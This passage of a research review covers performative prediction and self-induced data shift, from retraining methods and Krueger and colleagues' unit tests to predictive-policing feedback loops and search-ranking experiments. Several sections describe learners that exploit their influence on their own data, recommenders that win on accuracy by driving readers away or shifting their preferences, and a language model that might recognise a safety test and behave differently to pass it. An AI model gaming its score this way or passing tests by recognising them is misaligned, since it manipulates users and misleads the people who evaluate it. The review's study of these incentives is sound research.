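Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs only about d/Δ samples, or a thousand in this case, when the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters. It assumes that each example is a base value plus a shift proportional to the model's parameters. The first stage deploys randomly chosen models and estimates the shift by linear regression. It also deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect base values. The second stage simulates the data for any other model and finds the best one without further deployments. The drawback is that the first stage uses random models on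 real people.

Miller and colleagues tested the method on the simulated loan applicants that Perdomo and colleagues had used. With strong reactions (κ = 100, far above the limit for convexity), the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than with weak ones, while retraining one gradient step at a time stopped improving early. With κ = 0.0001, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples and was again more accurate than retraining. Applicants hardly change their features at that setting, so the stable and optimal models should be almost identical. Miller and colleagues take the result as evidence that stable models perform worse even when reactions are weak, but slow convergence of the retraining methods is a more likely explanation.

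### Following the full gradient

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) corrects the step that retraining takes. The slope of performative risk has two parts, one from changing the model while the data stay fixed and the other from the change in the data. Retraining uses only the first part, which in the coin example is 1.6θ − 0.4. This is zero at the stable point, θ = 0.25, so retraining stops there. The second part is −0.4θ, or −0.1 at that point, so a higher θ would still lower the risk.

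The method, performative gradient descent, estimates both parts. It starts with several ordinary gradient steps and records the data after each deployment. It then compares changes in the data's average with changes in the parameters to estimate how the next step will affect the data. This requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. The team must also know the general form of the distribution, for example that the data are normal with an unknown average. The convergence proof covers a model with one parameter and assumes that performative risk is convex.

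Pricing shows why the missing part matters. Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units at price p and can charge at most 8. A model that treats current sales as fixed always recommends a higher price, so retraining leads to a price of 8 and a revenue of 16, although a price of 5 would bring in 25. In a simulation with five goods, full retraining kept every price at the maximum, while performative gradient descent found the prices with the highest revenue. In a simulated spam filter, performative gradient descent reduced performative risk by about 9% compared with retraining by gradient steps. Both tests used artificial data whose form matched the method's assumptions. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extended the method to populations that take time to adapt.

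### Exploring with fewer assumptions

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats the problem as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries options and observes how well each one does. This approach doesn't require convexity or a known form for the data. Regret is the total extra risk of the deployed models compared with always deploying the optimal one.

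After deploying one model, the team can use the new data to calculate the loss of every other model. If another model is a distance d from the deployed one, its loss on the data its own deployment would produce differs from this by at most Lκd. In the coin example, a model at distance d from the stable one has a loss of 0.1875 + d² on the stable model's data, and its own data can lower this by at most 0.2d. If d is more than 0.2, its risk must therefore be above the stable model's 0.1875. A single deployment of the stable model thus shows that no slope below 0.05 or above 0.45 can improve on it.

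Their algorithm uses such limits to decide which models are still worth trying. It has to know upper limits on L and κ, and it may deploy poor models along the way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret after N deployments is at most about

√N + N^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lκ)^(d/(d+2)),

where d now measures how many dimensions the set of nearly optimal models fills. If κ is 0, only √N remains. If κ is positive and d is 10, halving the average regret per deployment can take about 4,000 times as many deployments. For a bank that changes its model once a year, this guarantee has no practical value.

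### Learning from data that the model has changed

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask whether a model trained on a sample will work for a whole population when both react to its predictions. For example, a company might test a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. If m of the n sampled drivers change their routes, the upper bound on the model's error in the wider population grows with m/n. Collecting more data does not by itself remove this part of the bound. If reactions are strong enough, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of times the company retrains the model on the changed sample.

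Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, drivers in the sample behave as the app predicts, so the app looks accurate, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The two-stage method avoids this problem by deploying random models and assuming a simple form for the reaction, so the changes show the effect of each model. Rodemann and colleagues assume only a limit on how strongly people react, so their guarantee has to allow for misleading changes.

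One recommendation is to use the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and to use the later samples to estimate how many people in the population will react. The first model has the tightest guarantee, but it is not always the best. In the coin example, it has a higher risk than the stable model that retraining reaches.

German labor records show how large the limits can be. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Rodemann and colleagues treated these changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's loss in the population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.3, of which reactions accounted for 0.29. This limit is loose, since a model that always forecasts 50% has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. In a second, partly simulated test, the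 limit rose as the share of people assigned to training increased from 1% to 50%. The higher limit means a weaker guarantee, but it does not show how much the model's actual error grows.

### Is low loss the right aim?

Low performative risk can come from outcomes that nobody wants. A lender's squared loss falls as much when almost everyone defaults as when almost everyone repays. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the average outcome always equals the forecast, and outcomes vary more when forecasts are higher. Every model is stable, so checking for stability doesn't help to choose between them. The optimal model forecasts 0 for everyone, and everyone's outcome is then 0, which would mean that every student fails if the outcomes were exam scores.

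Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for unwanted outcomes, such as a default rate far from a chosen target. The penalty does not affect retraining, because on a fixed data set it is the same for every model. It can only affect methods that anticipate changes in the data.

Someone still has to choose the target. Fybish and Susnjak report that Khosrowi distinguishes an appraisal view, on which a forecast's influence can be good, from a mitigation view, on which it should be counteracted. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory because appraisal may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, while mitigation may give up real benefits. The coin example supports the worry about credibility, since even a forecaster whose only goal is a low squared loss has a reason to announce 83% when the truth is 77%. But refusing all influence would also rule out a collision warning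 that prevents crashes.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures influence separately from accuracy. It defines performative power as a firm's ability to cause change in the people who use its algorithmic system. If moving an offer to the top of a page raised the share of users who click on it from 10% to 15%, the firm would have the power to shift that share by at least 5 percentage points, however accurate its forecasts were. The measure doesn't show whether the change is good for the users.

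A firm with little performative power can do no better than fit its model to current data, while a firm with a lot can gain by steering people towards more profitable behavior. In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalization increases it, and competition and outside options reduce it. They suggest that regulators could use performative power in antitrust cases, because estimating it requires little knowledge of the market, its products or its prices.

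## When does a learner exploit its effect on its own data?

The forecaster in the biased-coin example could lower its loss by exaggerating, but retraining never led it to do so, because each round treated the latest data as fixed. Krueger and colleagues asked which training procedures do find such gains. They call self-induced shift "auto-induced distributional shift" (ADS).

Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time for half of its readers and 50% of the time for the other half, whose tastes are erratic, so its overall accuracy is 70%. It could improve by learning more about the erratic readers, or it could show articles that drive them away, which would raise its accuracy to 90% without improving any of its predictions. The score doesn't distinguish between the two methods. Krueger and colleagues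 regard the second as a form of cheating, but a score that penalized every undesirable way of changing readers would be very hard to write. They therefore study how the choice of learning algorithm affects which method a learner finds.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would show the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner does show the behavior more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, memorizing the test answers would improve a model's test score, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

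Ordinary training is myopic because each update depends only on the error for the current reader. This similarly hides a recommender's incentive to drive readers away.

A learner's good behavior does not prove that an incentive is hidden from it. The learner may be too small to exploit the incentive, may have had too little data, or may have found an easier way to improve. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

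Hiding an incentive also differs from forbidding a behavior. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' views may still change them by accident. But it also has no incentive to keep their views fixed, and keeping them fixed would be a fault if a good argument ought to persuade them.

### A useless prediction that pays later

In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. The world has a hidden state, which is either hard or easy. The first number has mean 0 and variance σ² in the hard state, and is always 0 in the easy state. The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers is 0 in either state. However, a prediction above 0.5 for the second number puts the world in the easy state at the next step.

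Take σ² = 1 and add the two squared errors. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If it instead always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its loss on that number rises to about 1.25, but the first number is then always 0, so its total loss is also about 1.25. A myopic learner would not increase its current loss by 0.25 to reduce a later loss by 1. A learner passes the test if its prediction for the second number stays near 0 and fails if that prediction rises above 0.5.

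### A game against one's past self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the learner itself, one step earlier. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting raises the learner's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it did before. Steady cooperation therefore yields 0 per step and steady defection yields −1/2. The learner can't observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number, the probability p of cooperating. It learns by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if a high reward follows, and here only the reward at the present step counts. If the learner is as myopic as its designers intended, it should defect.

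The effect of raising p depends on whether the previous action is held fixed. If it is, raising p by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.05. But a policy that has been running for some time also chose the previous action, so its average reward is (p − 1)/2, and raising p by 0.1 increases this by 0.05. The learner's own updates treat the previous action as fixed, just as retraining ignores the part of performative risk that comes from changing the data. A procedure that compares policies after they have been running also counts each policy's effect on the previous action.

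### What selection reveals

With ordinary training, learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which periodically copies the best learners over the worst. Learners now often failed both tests, even though the losses and rewards were unchanged. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and when the copying happened more often.

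Population-based training ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval. After ten steps, a learner that has cooperated throughout earns 0 on that step, while one that has defected throughout earns −1/2, so selection favors the cooperator even though the learner's own updates push towards defection. Population-based training also copies the selected learner's parameters, along with settings such as the learning rate, so a cooperative policy can spread directly.

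Learners also failed when selection happened after every step, which leaves no longer span to select over. Krueger and colleagues explain this by a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it is probably enjoying the benefit. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defection. The learners do no updating of their own, and selection copies the best over the worst after each step:

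| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 over 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 over 2 |
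| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 over 2 |

Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. But under the same rules, defection dies out by step 6, which supports their point more strongly. In this simplified version, selection at every step can protect existing cooperation but can't start it, because a lone cooperator among steady defectors earns −1 at its first step and is removed immediately.

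None of these learners plans ahead or represents the effect of its actions. Selection keeps policies that happened to score well. A learner can therefore exploit a shift without foresight, though the tests don't show what a learner with foresight would do.

### Separating the two explanations

Population-based training selects over longer spans and also exploits the correlation between a policy and its state. Krueger and colleagues therefore ran two controls on the game, each with only one of these features.

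The first control replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which maximized the total reward over the last k steps. Learners cooperated only when k was above 1. A longer span matters because the benefit of cooperating arrives one step after the action, so the last benefit falls outside the span. Over k steps, steady cooperation loses 1/2 at every step but gains 1 at only k − 1 of them. Its net gain over steady defection is therefore k/2 − 1, which is −1/2 for one step, 0 for two and 4 for ten.

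The second control had no outer loop and gave no credit for future rewards. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. The learner chose the action with the higher estimate on 90% of steps and acted at random on the rest. If it were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But when a learner mostly repeats its previous action, its estimates mostly reflect cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2, so cooperating can get the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

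These learners never settled on cooperation. While a learner cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, so its estimate for defecting rises. When that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 each time and soon returns to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, they ended near −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

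In the full set of 30 runs, 10 learners failed, a smaller share than in the five runs. All 30 runs began with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and a starting state in which the learner had just cooperated. Without this preparation, every learner came to defect. But once a learner had settled on cooperating, it continued to do so even in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

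### The same effect between two learners

Economists have found a closely related effect while studying whether pricing algorithms can collude without being told to. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyzes two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the other's. When one begins to defect, the other soon does too, and joint defection lowers the value both assign to defecting. Neither cooperates often enough during this time to learn that cooperation now has a low payoff, so the value they assign to it stays close to what joint cooperation used to yield. This leads both to return to cooperating.

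In Krueger and colleagues' game, the learner's past self takes the place of the second player. Banchio and Mantegazza's work suggests that the Q-learning failures had a general cause and were not just a product of the artificial starting point. According to their work, the cycles disappear if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, including those it rarely takes.

How widely the effect occurs is less certain. Banchio and Mantegazza approximate learning as a continuous process. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that simulations can differ substantially from this approximation when each update has a fixed size. When the learning rate fell from 0.05 to 0.005, cooperation emerged in a narrower range of games. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) extends this work to learners that remember the previous round and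 never stop exploring. It argues that the harm from collusion depends on how well the collusion withstands the noise from this constant exploration.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied the general case in which rewards can depend on the policy itself. A policy is ratifiable if no other action would earn more in the conditions that the policy creates, so the concept is similar to performative stability. They proved that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that a learner sometimes can't converge to any policy. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they also showed that learners relying on estimates of action values can converge only to ratifiable policies. Steady cooperation is not ratifiable in the game against one's past self, because defecting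 would earn 1/2 more. This fits the behavior of the Q-learners, which cooperated most of the time but kept switching.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. The site draws a user. Types with greater loyalty to the site are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article this user will click and puts one at the top of the page.
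3. The user clicks on an article, with probabilities that depend on the user type's interests.
4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows.

The last step adds both covariate shift (through loyalty) and concept shift (through interests) to the simulation. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps.

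With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The results were similar for other settings, as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Some of the extra shift could be a by-product of accuracy. A recommender that finds a user's favorite topic more accurately shows it more often, which strengthens the user's interest in it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less shift than ordinary training at low accuracy, and with more shift only above 60% accuracy. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But shift also makes users easier to predict and builds up over time, so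 comparing learners at equal accuracy doesn't fully separate cause from effect.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide a better control. They reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and scored learners for selection using the preferences that users would have had if the recommendations had not influenced them. Changing users' preferences could then no longer help a learner get selected. Preferences drifted less, with little loss of accuracy, so the incentive accounted for part of the drift.

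The incentive to influence users did not account for all of the drift in their interests. A recommender that chose articles at random also caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only where accidental influence is harmless, and Farquhar and colleagues note that harmlessness is hard to prove for any real system.

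The simulation shows that when readers respond in this way, adding selection on accuracy can increase the shift without any change to the stated goal. It can't show whether real readers respond this way, because its designers chose how the simulated readers respond.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, both numbered from 0, learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the interval between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. In the game, a cooperator then lowers its own reward by 1/2 and raises the reward of the next learner to arrive, a rival for selection, by 1.

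Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection. Populations of ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, there were also no Q-learners that cooperated most of the time.

Swapping did not work in the news simulation. The copies began with the same users, but their audiences diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience kept encountering others with different tastes. Swapping mainly slowed learning when population-based training was off, and made no significant difference to the shift when it was on.

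Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping could backfire. It reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but the more varied experience eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences then drifted further. They add that each learner returns to the same copies at regular intervals, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A company that divided its readers into groups could not easily ensure this, because people in different groups share news with each other.

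### Causal diagrams of incentives

Unit tests reveal an incentive only after someone has trained a learner. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead look for incentives in the system's design. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. One variable is the agent's decision, and one or more others represent utility, the quantity the agent should maximize.

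An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could change its expected utility by influencing X alone. In symbols, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent observes. Here U is the utility under the policy, and U_(X_d) is what the utility would be if X took the value that decision d would give it while the actual decision stayed the same. Suppose 20% of users would click on a certain post, but 30% would do so if their opinions were what they would become after seeing inflammatory posts. The difference of 10 percentage points comes entirely through opinion, so the recommender has an incentive to influence opinion.

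Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

decision → X → utility.

In the recommender's diagram, posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so a path runs from posts to clicks through opinions. One way to cut this path is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The path through predicted clicks remains, so the system is still rewarded for choosing posts that suit the user.

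The diagram needs no numbers, but this means it can't show how strong an incentive is. Whoever draws it must also know which variables affect which. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, it shows which incentives can be present, but not which ones a particular algorithm will reveal.

In the game against one's past self, suppose utility is the present reward. No path leads to it from the present action through the next state, so the diagram predicts no incentive to cooperate. That prediction is correct for the plain REINFORCE learner. Population-based training adds a path, because it evaluates policies by rewards that depend on their earlier actions. A diagram of only the inner learner omits this path. The Q-learner cooperated without any such path, which does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns optimal policies and this learner misestimated the value of its actions.

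### Can a myopic learner reason its way to cooperation?

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Training that gives no credit for later rewards may still produce a system that doesn't decide myopically. In the paper's main example, pressing a button adds 1 to the reward in the present episode and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next, so a myopic agent should press it.

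An agent that reasons about itself might refrain. It may expect its predecessor to have reasoned the same way, and conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, so it has avoided the loss of 10. This agent infers the same correlation that the Q-learner was misled by after learning it from past rewards.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button makes every agent after step 1,000 lose 10, and an agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10%, the expected loss exceeds the gain of 1, and even a purely selfish, short-sighted agent won't press the button. These are thought experiments about agents far more sophisticated than any in the unit tests.

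*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers who created the tests, proposes trying the game on language models. The more straightforward version would fine-tune a model on the game, rewarding it only for the present step, and check whether it learns to cooperate. The researcher would treat cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But a model might cooperate because it is imitating people who plan ahead. The original paper is also probably in its training data, so it might recognize the test and defect to pass. One reader suggested running the test in an invented language so that the model could not simply imitate its training text. The proposal includes no results.

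## What do deployed systems and realistic trials show?

In most of the simulations so far, the designers decided how people would react. Studies of deployed systems can measure the reaction, but they differ in whether they can show that the system changed its own data, that its score rose as a result, and that training or its owners selected it for that effect.

Forecasts can change the data they are tested on and become less accurate as a result. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that forecast each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low forecast. If the help works, more of these students graduate and the forecasts turn out less accurate. The same happens to hospital forecasts of readmission when follow-up care succeeds. When a system's effect on the data does make it more accurate, the gain may be an accident that nothing in its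 training favored.

| Design | Did the system change its data? | Did its score rise as a result? | Did selection favor this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only under the assumed reactions | Only under the assumed reactions | Only under the assumed reactions |
| Randomly altering what a real system shows people | Yes, at least in the short run | Only if researchers also track the score | No |
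| Using an unplanned change in a real system | Yes, if the groups are comparable | Only if researchers also track the score | No |
| Training copies with and without the incentive, then deploying them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Krueger and colleagues used the last design for their news recommender, but only with simulated readers. None of the field studies below uses it.

### Patrols that create records

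Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. PredPol, one of the most widely used products, divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and estimates a crime rate for each. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) give the rate at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the t_i are the times of earlier recorded crimes. Each new record raises the estimate by θω, and the increase then fades at rate ω. The formula uses recorded crimes, which are only some of the crimes that happen. A patrol that finds a crime nobody would have reported adds a term to the sum, and this makes another patrol more likely.

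In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. Police there had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that resembled the city's. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland. But the algorithm, run on police records for every day of 2011, would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

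This first result involves no feedback, because the algorithm's choices had no effect on later records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by assuming that officers record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares then grew larger than it had without the extra records. Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves, so the run shows how the algorithm responds to extra records but not how many extra records patrols create.

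In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This limits how far the Oakland result applies to the company's customers. Victims often report burglaries and car thefts whether or not a patrol is nearby, while drug offenses usually enter the records because an officer found them.

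### One officer and two neighborhoods

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, with a different color for each neighborhood. Every day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball, send the officer to the neighborhood of that color, and put the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the neighborhood's true crime rate.
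3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same color.

If two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols between them depends only on their starting records and chance. The two Oakland neighborhoods with the most records started with 609 and 379. If their true crime rates had been equal from then on, the first would have kept receiving about 62% of patrols, give or take 1.5 points, and collecting more data would not have corrected the imbalance.

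If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. From an even split, B at first gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains, so the officer visits B more often, which increases B's lead. The forecast's score also rises. In the limit, the forecast predicts that every recorded crime will be in B and is always right, although 48% of crimes happen in A.

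It can take an extremely long time to reach that limit. On average, A's total of recorded crimes grows in proportion to B's total raised to the power 10/11. If both start with 100 recorded crimes, B's total has to reach about 205,000 before A's share of patrols falls to a third. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, and so does a shorter memory, because each new record then counts for more. In the Oakland simulation, the true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Patrols converged on the neighborhood with more crime over 1,000 simulated days.

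Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both neighborhoods wherever the officer goes. The last row of the table applies the formula of Ensign and colleagues to data that give equal weight to patrol discoveries and residents' reports:

| | Patrols sent to B (crime rates of 10% and 11%) | Patrols sent to the busier Oakland neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to true crime | 52.4% | 56.7% |
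| Patrol discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Discoveries and reports | 53.6% | 59.9% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasize that the split in the last row is still wrong. But the error has shrunk from more than 40 percentage points to about 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. In their simulation of PredPol's own algorithm, however, the forecasts varied widely from run to run, and the loop seemed to persist even with many reported crimes.

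The model also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that drops this assumption. Forecasts based on victims' reports identified too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police. Using residents' reports can therefore weaken a feedback loop but introduce a different bias.

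Semsar and colleagues also discuss a test in which Chapman and colleagues spread simulated crime at random across an area. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days with feedback, but none appeared without it. Semsar and colleagues point out that patrols always went to the ten highest-ranked places, however small the differences between places, so the shortage of police may have produced the hot spots.

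The loop can arise without sophisticated software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive policing and hot spots policing, the older practice of patrolling places with many recorded crimes. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm and a standard hot-spot method both drifted towards sending more officers to white neighborhoods, the opposite of the Oakland pattern.

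### What real patrols changed

Los Angeles police tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 squares to patrol. The map came from either the algorithm or the department's analysts, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-founded PredPol, analyzed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts' squares, but the algorithm's squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly.

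This trial could not have detected most feedback loops. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, so extra arrests did not enter its next forecast. The two kinds of map also alternated at random, so both kinds of patrol affected the same crime records and there was no separate history for each.

The Markup (2021), a news organization, analyzed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 police agencies. The forecasts were concentrated in neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with a forecast as on days without one. This suggests that the doubling in Los Angeles came from the algorithm's choice of places rather than from the forecasts' effect on officers. But nearly every department refused to disclose how officers had responded to the forecasts, so officers may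 have ignored many of them.

The clearest evidence that patrols change crime records comes from a change in PredPol, a program that chooses squares for police to patrol. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. At first, PredPol chose its daytime squares using records of car break-ins, vehicle theft, robbery and assault, along with calls about gunshots. In November 2019 it added home and commercial burglaries, which changed the squares officers received. The software kept calculating squares under the old rule in the background, so Jabri could compare the squares officers received with similar ones they would have received without the change.

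When officers received a square, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per thousand squares per shift, or nearly 30%. Jabri found no sign that crime had moved to neighboring squares. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand, but the exact size is doubtful because the increase is larger than the average for such squares, 0.49. Residents may be more likely to call when police are nearby, or officers may have heard the shots themselves. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents also rose.

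The forecasts therefore changed their own data, because patrols reduced some of the records that the algorithm used and increased others. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes a department includes. In this city, the decrease was about five times as large as the increase. If the software counts all records equally, a typical forecast would partly cancel itself, because a patrolled square has less recorded crime and then drops in the ranking. Adding traffic incidents to the data would push the loop in the opposite direction.

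The selected squares changed often. Between May 2019 and March 2020, the old rule selected 1,924 squares at least once. It selected nearly half of them for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6% for more than 100. With a strong self-reinforcing loop, the rule would have kept selecting the same squares. But it could have rotated among nearby squares, so a neighborhood might still have had constant patrols.

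Like the extra help in schools, deterrence makes the forecasts look less accurate. None of these studies tested for selection. PredPol fits its parameters to past records, which doesn't favor settings that will create more records later. But a police department could introduce such selection if it renewed a contract because officers kept finding crime in the forecast squares.

### How much a ranking moves clicks

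A search engine's influence on its data is easier to measure because researchers can randomize the order of its results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this without Google's cooperation. Their browser extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it rearranged the page at random. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 45,625 usable clicks during their ordinary searches, almost all on Google.

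Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. The table gives this and other changes as the proportion of its clicks that the first result lost:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | about 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
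| Moved down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension could hide these boxes but not create them, so the researchers measured the effect of adding a box by comparing pages with and without it.

Moving the first result down two places lowered its share of clicks by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power, its ability to change what users do, is therefore at least that large for these volunteers and this kind of change. The researchers recruited the volunteers personally or by email, so they may not be typical users. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain, in the antitrust case in which it fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favoring Google's own shopping service.

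In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the first result received the most clicks. They infer that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. A company that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore tend to confirm whatever order it already used. Clicks still carried some information about quality, because Google's usual first result attracted more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

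The experiment shows that rankings change click data, but it did not test whether Google's own scores improve as a result or whether its training favors rankings that steer people. It also could not detect lasting changes in users' interests, because the same person saw different rankings from one search to the next and the analysis assumes that none of them affected later searches. If a ranking did change someone's interests, the change would bias the comparison instead of showing up as a measured effect.

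Influence on the data can also lower a system's score. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, consistently overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's own recommendations, which began suggesting flu-related searches to people who were not ill. On this account, one part of the company contaminated another's data. This is an after-the-fact explanation rather than an experimental result.

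### Detecting influence in a data stream

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a way to separate a model's influence on its incoming data from outside change. Their method, CheckerBoard, replaces some of a model's predictions with a fixed pattern that reverses on a schedule:

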